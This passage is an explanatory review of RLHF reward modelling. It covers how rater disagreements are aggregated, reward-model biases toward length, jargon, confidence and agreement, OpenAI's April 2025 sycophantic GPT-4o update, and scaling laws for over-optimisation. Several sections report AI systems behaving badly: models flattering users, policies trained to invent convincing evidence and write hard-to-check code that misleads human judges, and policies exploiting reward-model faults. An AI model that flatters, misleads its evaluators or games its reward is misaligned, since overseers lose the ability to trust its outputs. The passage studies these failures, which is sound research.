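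Borda counts also ignore how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Most users gain slightly when the chatbot leaves the grants out, while a few lose a great deal. If 80% prefer the answer without the grants, that answer scores 1.39 higher. Ratings could show that including the grants does more good on average, but they prove that no method can always recover this average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

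The ranking does match the average benefit when disagreement is only random noise of the same kind for every answer. Real reward models also depart from the theorem's assumptions, because they infer scores from text and most answers appear only once in their training data. The theorem is still good evidence that collecting more comparisons won't remove the problem.

### Predicting a distribution

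A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss when a rater prefers A is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. Another version predicts the probability of each of several possible scores.

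They tested both on Anthropic's comparisons, with the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements mixed together. They then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The model that predicted the probability of each score did worse when they used its average score, at 32.1%. When they instead judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores, the figure fell to 13.4%, with an accuracy on helpfulness of 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

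That is a small loss for a large gain in safety. But ranking answers by their worst plausible score gives a near-veto to the people who most dislike an answer. This may be right for dangerous advice, but it would work poorly for choosing jokes.

To spot disputed pairs, Zhang and colleagues improved on this method by also training on ties and strength of preference. Their model predicted choices as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% on MultiPref, against 66.3%). The earlier loss reached only 53.3% on the same data, so the details of training matter a lot. A wide distribution doesn't show whether people hold different values or are just guessing.

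### Separate rewards for separate people

A developer who knows who gave each judgement can fit a different reward for each rater or group:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r_g(x,\text{chosen}) - r_g(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

Here $g$ is the rater's group. In the weight-loss example, one group's reward would favour A and the other's would favour B, so both views would be kept rather than averaged.

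Training a separate reward model for each person takes a lot of data. MultiPref has about 42,000 judgements from 227 raters, or roughly 184 each, which is too few. Personalised methods therefore need to share most of what they learn across raters. The developer also has to work out which group a new user belongs to, which may mean collecting personal information or guessing. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work on reward models for diverse preferences relied on simulated disagreements, so its results are weak evidence about real users.

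Personalisation makes most sense for choices that mainly affect the user, such as length or tone. It doesn't settle whether a chatbot should give advice that could hurt someone, because a user's preference for such advice doesn't make it safe.

### Who chooses whose judgement counts?

The developer chooses how to combine conflicting judgements, even when the choice looks like a technical setting. Using a multiplier of 3 instead of 1 lets the four objectors outweigh the six others. Dropping inconsistent raters can also change labels, as it reportedly did for 18.6% of requests in PluriHarms. Benchmark scores can't determine which choice is right, because a benchmark's labels also depend on someone's choice of judges and rule.

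Developers can find out how much the choice of rule matters by keeping every individual judgement, with its strength and an anonymous rater number, and fitting the reward model under several rules. Most pairs will probably have the same winner under every rule. People should read the pairs whose winner changes, correct any factual errors, and write down a policy for the rest. If the pairs involve possible harm, the people deciding should include some who would be harmed, such as people with eating disorders for weight-loss advice.

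## What do reward models reward by mistake?

Reward models often give an answer a higher score for being long, tidy, confident or agreeable, even when it is no better than its rival. Raters may themselves prefer a quality that they shouldn't, and the reward model learns that preference correctly. Or the reward model may rely on a cue that raters did not use but that tended to appear in the answers they liked. For example, if raters choose thorough advice and thorough advice is usually longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, including padding.

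More judgements from the same raters won't correct a reward model that has learned a taste they share, such as a liking for flattery. A reward model that has confused length with thoroughness needs a different remedy, which is training on examples in which a long answer is worse than a short one.

### The same pairs, judged by people and by reward models

Length and thoroughness vary together in ordinary preference data, so the data can't show which one a reward model is rewarding. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had people and reward models judge pairs of answers made to differ mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

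1. The team collected 100 questions for each feature.
2. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to take it out again. Both versions had then been through a rewrite, so traces of rewriting were less likely to affect the comparison.
3. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted.
4. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork, scored the same pairs.

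On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. In both cases, the reward models chose the worse-written version much more often than people did, which is good evidence of the second kind of error.

A high rate of disagreement does not always mean bias. The reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, but they chose the flattering version slightly less often overall than people did. In many of these disagreements, the models must therefore have rejected the flattering version when people chose it.

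The reward model's preference for jargon seems to have come from its training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to that rate alone would score the answer with jargon 0.18 higher. With the KL penalty's β at 0.1, even this small difference would lead ideal training to multiply that answer's odds by about 5.8. On the controlled pairs, people liked jargon less than the training labels implied, so in the training data it had probably appeared alongside something else that raters wanted.

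The people who judged the controlled pairs were different from those whose choices trained the reward models, so some of the gap may be a difference between the two groups. The new judges also had to justify each choice, and a feature is easier to notice when almost nothing else differs. Having the original raters judge the controlled pairs too would make the comparison cleaner.

### Length and formatting

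*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point on length. According to the summary in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), it found that a policy trained against a reward model built from Stack Exchange upvotes learned to write long answers of lower quality.

Some newer reward models have the opposite fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. Each school mathematics question had three solutions: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 180, and a padded correct one of about 480. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the padded correct solution above the wrong one as often as it did the short correct solution.

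The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded, sometimes preferring a short wrong one. Fein and colleagues link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The overcorrection may be smaller for advice or essays, which don't have the natural stopping point of a mathematics solution.

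A correction for length bias can appear to work across prompts while leaving a bias among answers to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published correction that estimates how scores rise with length across many prompts and then subtracts the trend. Across all prompts together, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Only the within-prompt correlation matters for best-of-n sampling, which chooses among answers to the same prompt.

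Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against a strong open reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$R = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

As the penalty weight λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. With no penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

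Their explanation is that hedges take up words, so a policy can shorten its answers by dropping them, and the reward model scores confident answers higher anyway. This is plausible, but it explains the confidence better than the loss of accuracy. Forcing answers to be short may have damaged the policy's ability to recall facts when writing its own answers (its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change). Either way, a developer who checked only answer length would have missed the damage. None of the 30 published bias corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out this kind of side effect.

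Reward models' preference for lists comes mostly from the human raters, and it may not be a mistake. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, models chose the list over ordinary prose 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often as the reward models did. In the training data, when only one of the two answers was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. However, the experiment's questions were single sentences from a public chatbot site, many of which probably suit a list, and people were told to pay close attention to formatting. They might like lists much less in other kinds of writing, such as a letter of condolence.

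Fein and colleagues also found a subtler bias: all five reward models scored text somewhat higher or lower when it was in the style of particular language models. They measured style by comparing how predictable each answer was to one language model with how predictable it was to nine others. The correlations between this measure and the reward scores averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Raters are unlikely to have judged answers this way on purpose. But the researchers did not hold answer quality constant, so a style may have scored well because the model that writes in it gives better answers.

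### Confident tone

Wen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) for the finding that people are more likely to approve a flawed answer if it sounds assertive. A reward model trained on such judgements can therefore learn to reward assertiveness.

Fein and colleagues measured how far current reward models share the preference. They took short answers to questions with known solutions and added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of them. In their view, a good reward model should rank the answers in this order:

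$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five reward models mistakenly preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge. Hedging the right answer also lowered their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on these scores earns more reward by never admitting doubt, even when it is guessing.

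In a second test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence on the questions they got right. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of the five and almost zero for the DeBERTa model.

No people judged these answers, so we don't know from this study whether the reward models exaggerate their raters' preference for confidence or merely reproduce it. The bias seems fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged the difference between the reward models' internal activity on hedged and unhedged answers, then removed that component before calculating the score. This weakened the preference for unhedged answers in every model and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, at 70.1%.

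Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favor vague answers. The models can also favor confident ones, because an answer can be both vague and confident. For example, "Exercise supports health and improves well-being" sounds certain but commits the writer to very little.

### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in several commercial chatbots. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the study also found that raters in existing preference data were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views.

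Current reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model answered correctly without a hint, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often each one preferred the suggested answer. Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
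| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |

The AllenAI model is the clearest case of sycophancy, since it followed nearly all of the user's correct suggestions and more than half of the wrong ones. The DeBERTa model was no more likely to accept a right suggestion than a wrong one, so the extra text may simply have confused it. Confusion may also explain some of the Skywork models' errors. When the user suggested a right answer that Skywork-Llama-8B had chosen without help, the model rejected it 11% of the time.

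The researchers tried to remove this bias with the method they had used on the preference for confidence, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with right ones or causing other problems. This makes sense because users are often right, so a good answer often agrees with them.

It is less clear whether raters or reward models are more to blame. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues, concludes that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. In their analysis, what matters is whether agreement and reward go together among the starting policy's answers. If a share $p$ of those answers agree with the user, light training changes that share by roughly

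$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{disagree}}\right)$$

where each $\bar r$ is an average reward. Suppose half of the answers agree with the user, and they score 0.1 higher on average. With β at 1, the share rises from 50% to about 52.5%. With β at 0.1 the approximation is less accurate, but if every agreeing answer has the same advantage, the share rises to 73%.

The conclusion partly follows from the assumption that the reward model has unlimited data and so can't make mistakes of its own. The analysis shows that a bias among raters is enough to make a policy sycophantic, but it doesn't show that real reward models add nothing to the bias.

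The controlled pairs give some support to the view that reward models aren't the main problem, at least for flattery. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less. General-purpose language models used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. These were 2025 models and newer ones may differ, but replacing human raters with AI judges could make sycophancy worse. This test mostly measured tone. An answer can contradict the user politely, or endorse a false belief without any flattery, so a reward model might do well on a test of tone and badly on a test of agreement with false beliefs, or the reverse.

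### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

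OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT‑4o update that combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

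OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.3 higher. If the main reward has 90% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.15 lower overall. If the two rewards have equal weight, it scores 0.05 higher, and training will start to encourage flattery.

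The update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the positive results from users over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

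The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs reward. If people enjoy flattery, they will give it a thumbs-up in training and prefer it in the trial. This looks mainly like the first kind of error, in which people did prefer the quality, although OpenAI gives no figures for how much each change contributed. The company said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

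### Wrong answers that look right

Training on human feedback could also teach a policy to hide its mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested this with two tasks that have known answers. In one, the policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

The reading task used two policies, one trained against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other against a general reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The programming policy had no learned reward model. It was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which stood in for the simple checks that people had run in a pilot study.

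People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. The reading judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programming judges were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per answer and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

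| Task and reward | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The policies' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but judges approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward model, judges were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise. The judges also spent at least as much time on the later answers, so reduced effort can't explain it either.

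The trained reading policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Before training, a policy might defend one answer at first and the other by the end, which made the mistake obvious. Some of the harm therefore came from what would normally count as better writing. The trained programming policy wrote code that was hard to read but passed the judges' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead trained policies on true correctness, the policies' wrong answers misled people far less often.

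*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems with this experiment. During training, the code cut the passages so short that an estimated 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable, and the reward models were never given the passages. The policy could not learn to answer correctly and the reward models could not check its answers, so training could only teach it to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their policies answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

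They then corrected the set-up for the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the policy's passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on the full passage. They did not repeat the human study, the version with the task-specific reward model or the programming training. In the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

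Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that many companies also have to shorten long inputs, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second argument is somewhat convincing, because reading the passage at an ordinary speed would take about 15 minutes, five times as long as the judges had. But the original paper presented its methods as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions.

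The judges did become worse at spotting wrong answers, but the size of the effect doesn't reliably indicate how large it would be in a well-run project. The experiment is better evidence about an extreme case in which the reward can't detect whether an answer is true. Expert work may sometimes come close to this, for example when a rater has five minutes to judge a legal memo that cites forty cases.

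### Equally good answers and the loss of variety

Reward models also make a less obvious mistake when several answers are equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and 25 ratings on each of 750 single answers. They compared these with the scores of six highly ranked reward models.

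On all 500 pairs, the correlation between the six reward models' preferences and people's ranged from 0.05 to 0.40. It was lower when the answers were of similar quality or people disagreed. For the best model, it fell from 0.40 to 0.21 on the 60% of pairs whose two answers people rated most alike, and to 0.17 on the 65% with the most disagreement. For one of the Skywork models, it fell from 0.17 to 0.03 and 0.02, respectively.

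Part of this fall is a statistical effect, since any scorer will look worse on pairs with little real difference. Jiang and colleagues also tested scores based only on how predictable each answer was to ordinary language models, and these became less accurate too. On the full set, those simple scores had correlations of 0.31 to 0.46 with people's preferences, higher than five of the six reward models, even though reward models are trained specifically to predict preferences.

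If a reward model gives different scores to equally good answers, training could reduce variety. Suppose a policy writes ten goldfish poems equally often and people like them all equally well, but the reward model mistakenly scores one 0.3 higher than the rest. With β at 0.1, ideal training multiplies that poem's odds against each of the others by about 20, and its share of the output rises from 10% to 69%. Users who asked repeatedly would often get the same poem, though they would see nothing wrong with any single one.

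Chatbots repeat themselves a great deal. Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 language models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. For 79% of the requests, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most called it a river and a smaller group called it a weaver.

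Jiang and colleagues do not claim that reward models caused the convergence on "time is a river". The phrase was a cliché long before chatbots, so the models could have learned it from ordinary text, and they may also have trained on one another's output. To find out how much reward models contribute, researchers could train copies of the same policy against several reward models and measure the variety of answers before and after. If variety falls every time but the favourite answer changes with the reward model, arbitrary differences in scores are probably responsible. If every policy comes to favour the river metaphor, the cause is more likely to be the starting policy or a preference that all the reward models share.

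## What happens when a model is optimised hard against its reward model?

The policy's answers typically improve at first, then get worse as over-optimisation sets in. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarising policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had human raters compare the results with human-written summaries. Mild optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further improvement. Under the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

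That curve describes one reward model. To find out how the curve changes with the reward model's size or training data, researchers need many such curves, and human judgements for all of them would cost too much. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of human raters.

### A model in place of the raters

The experiment had five steps.

1. Take InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and treat its scores as the gold reward.
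2. Sample pairs of answers and let the gold model label them. The answer with the higher gold score always wins. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the team kept back 10% for testing.
3. Train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.
4. Optimise a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.
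5. Score the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

The team shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. A gold reward of 1 therefore means a gain of 1 over the starting policy.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-n picked using a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| Samples | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
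|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only go up as n grows, because the highest score is taken from a larger sample. The gold score varies erratically with n on a single prompt and follows a smooth curve only when averaged over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, a ranking few people would agree with.

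### The two laws

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. They found that the average gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with different values of α and β for each method and each reward model. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation drags it down. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty's β.)

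Take best-of-n with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The peak is always at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With these values the decline is hardly a practical worry, because nobody samples 24 million answers to one prompt. But the result is very sensitive to β. If β were 0.5, the peak would come at about 6 samples, and at 147 the policy would be no better than it was at the start.

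Under the reinforcement-learning law, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The law can't be right for very small distances, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning increases KL divergence faster than best-of-n because each training step builds on the last. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of distance made the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

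The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after seeing all the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence.

### What moves the peak?

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training a reward model on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, while training it on 8,000 different ones helped a lot.

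In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. A developer who could see only the proxy reward would conclude that the penalty had helped.

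In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and named the better one, and the gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. Larger reward models again produced better policies, even when the reward model was already larger than the policy. But policy size seemed to matter more than in Gao and colleagues' study. With reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion one at around step 320, and two smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of the run. Larger policies may find a reward model's weaknesses sooner. They may also just change faster per step, which would make them peak earlier here because this comparison counts training steps, whereas Gao and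 colleagues' used KL divergence.

Raychev and colleagues also got their best results with the weakest KL penalty they tried. This doesn't contradict the earlier laws, because even the policy trained with that penalty had moved less than 1 nat from its starting point, by the team's rough estimates, and so was probably still on the rising part of the curve.

### Selection for noise

Part of the gap between proxy and gold reward is just luck. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus a random error, with both normally distributed and independent. Choosing the answers with high proxy scores then selects for good answers and for lucky errors at the same time. On average,

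$$\text{gold gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the error variance is half the gold variance, the fraction is 1/1.5, or two-thirds. An answer that scores 3 above average on the proxy is therefore only 2 above average on the gold reward. For the same reason, students with the top marks in an exam tend to do slightly worse in a resit.

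This kind of error makes the proxy overstate gains in quality, but it never makes quality fall. A proxy gain of 6 would still mean a gold gain of 4. Some errors do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount but still picks the best one every time.

### Why does quality fall?

Gao and colleagues use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, who divide Goodhart effects into four types.

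| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores partly reflect luck | The reward model happens to overrate one poem |
| Extremal | The policy reaches answers unlike any in the training data | Longer answers were better up to 500 words, so the policy writes 5,000 |
| Causal | The reward model rewards something that goes with quality but doesn't produce it | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy adds padding |
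| Adversarial | The policy deliberately manipulates the reward model | The policy works out what the scorer overrates and writes that |

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Gao et al. attribute the fall in quality mainly to extremal effects. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that the laws might break down for more capable models. Current models are much more capable than GPT-3, so this warning deserves more weight now than in 2022.

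An extremal failure can start from a kind of output that is very rare. For example, a policy might write goldfish poems of which 49.5% are dull, 49.5% are good and 1% are gushing. The reward model correctly scores the dull poems at 0 and the good ones at 1, but it scores the gushing ones at 2 when their gold reward is −1. The table shows how the ideal policy changes as the KL penalty gets weaker.

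| KL penalty's β | Share of gushing poems | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 7% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 52% | 1.51 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Before training, this reward model would have looked excellent, because it picks the better of two randomly paired poems of different kinds 96% of the time.

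Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a rule for where the turning point comes. They study simulated robots that plan their movements by searching for actions a learned reward model scores highly, but the mathematics also covers the ideal policy under a KL penalty:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(\text{gold}, \text{proxy})$$

The average and the covariance are both taken over the policy's current answers. As the penalty weakens, quality improves as long as the higher-scoring answers tend to be better. At first the reward model mostly separates good poems from dull ones, so the covariance is positive. Once the dull poems are nearly gone, the main choice is between good poems and gushing ones, and the reward model scores the gushing ones higher, so the covariance turns negative and quality falls.

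As optimisation increases, quality can rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possible patterns: a steady rise, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. Bakshi and Bose found several of these patterns in practice. Searching harder against the learned reward helped a robot arm open a window throughout the range they tested, while two simulated walkers improved and then got worse. With 500 labels, the arm's performance at opening a drawer declined from the start.

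### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may give no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but still far more common than under a normal distribution. Some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and being no better than it.

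Suppose the starting policy gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. A new policy gives that answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by about 10, even though its other answers are no better. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08 nats, so the penalty is less than 0.01 when β is 0.1.

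If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty improves the answers without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore checked for light tails in two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 chatbot-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both models are old and small.

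Light-tailed independent errors can't produce the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. The errors in OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than those in the open ones. Kwa and colleagues think, with good reason, that the errors were more likely not independent of quality. If errors are independent, whatever their distribution, a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to reach a given score, so selecting for high scores can at worst return quality to where it started. A policy that ends up worse than it began has therefore probably found faults that raise its score from the reward model, as with the gushing poems.

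A reward model's errors can distort which answers score highest even if they average to zero at every level of quality. If it scores excellent answers accurately but average ones very noisily, most of the highest scores go to average answers that it overrated by chance.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

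$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller of K and log M limits how much the policy can improve. When K is well below log M, the policy could still improve with more optimisation, but once K is well above log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm.

The proof treats the gold rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, a fraction p of the answers are suitable. The upper bound has two parts.

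**The limit from divergence.** A standard inequality says that for any function $f$ of the chosen answer,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{f}]$$

Let $f$ be $t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the answer's gold reward and $t$ is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so for a normal distribution the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

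$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

**The limit from data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data says nothing about any others, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can't do better than to find the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. With a small adjustment for prompts that no compared answer suits,

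$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

Both limits apply, so the gain can't exceed the smaller one. The team also constructed a case in which a policy achieves a gain of the same order, whether the labels are perfect or noisy.

When the gain is limited by the amount of data, it grows very slowly as more is added. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons multiplies the gain by $\sqrt{\log 100{,}000/\log 10{,}000} = \sqrt{5/4}$, an increase of about 12%. Another 12% would take about 1.8 million comparisons in total. These figures depend somewhat on how well comparisons carry over between prompts. If only 1% of the compared answers are relevant to a new prompt, the full bound rises by about 20% for the same tenfold increase in data.

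The law is a poor guide to the minimum number of comparisons needed. Taken literally, it implies that about 24 comparisons can support best-of-64, but Gao and colleagues' reward models were near chance when trained on 2,000. The bound describes the most anyone could learn from the data, whereas a real reward model first has to learn what makes text good.

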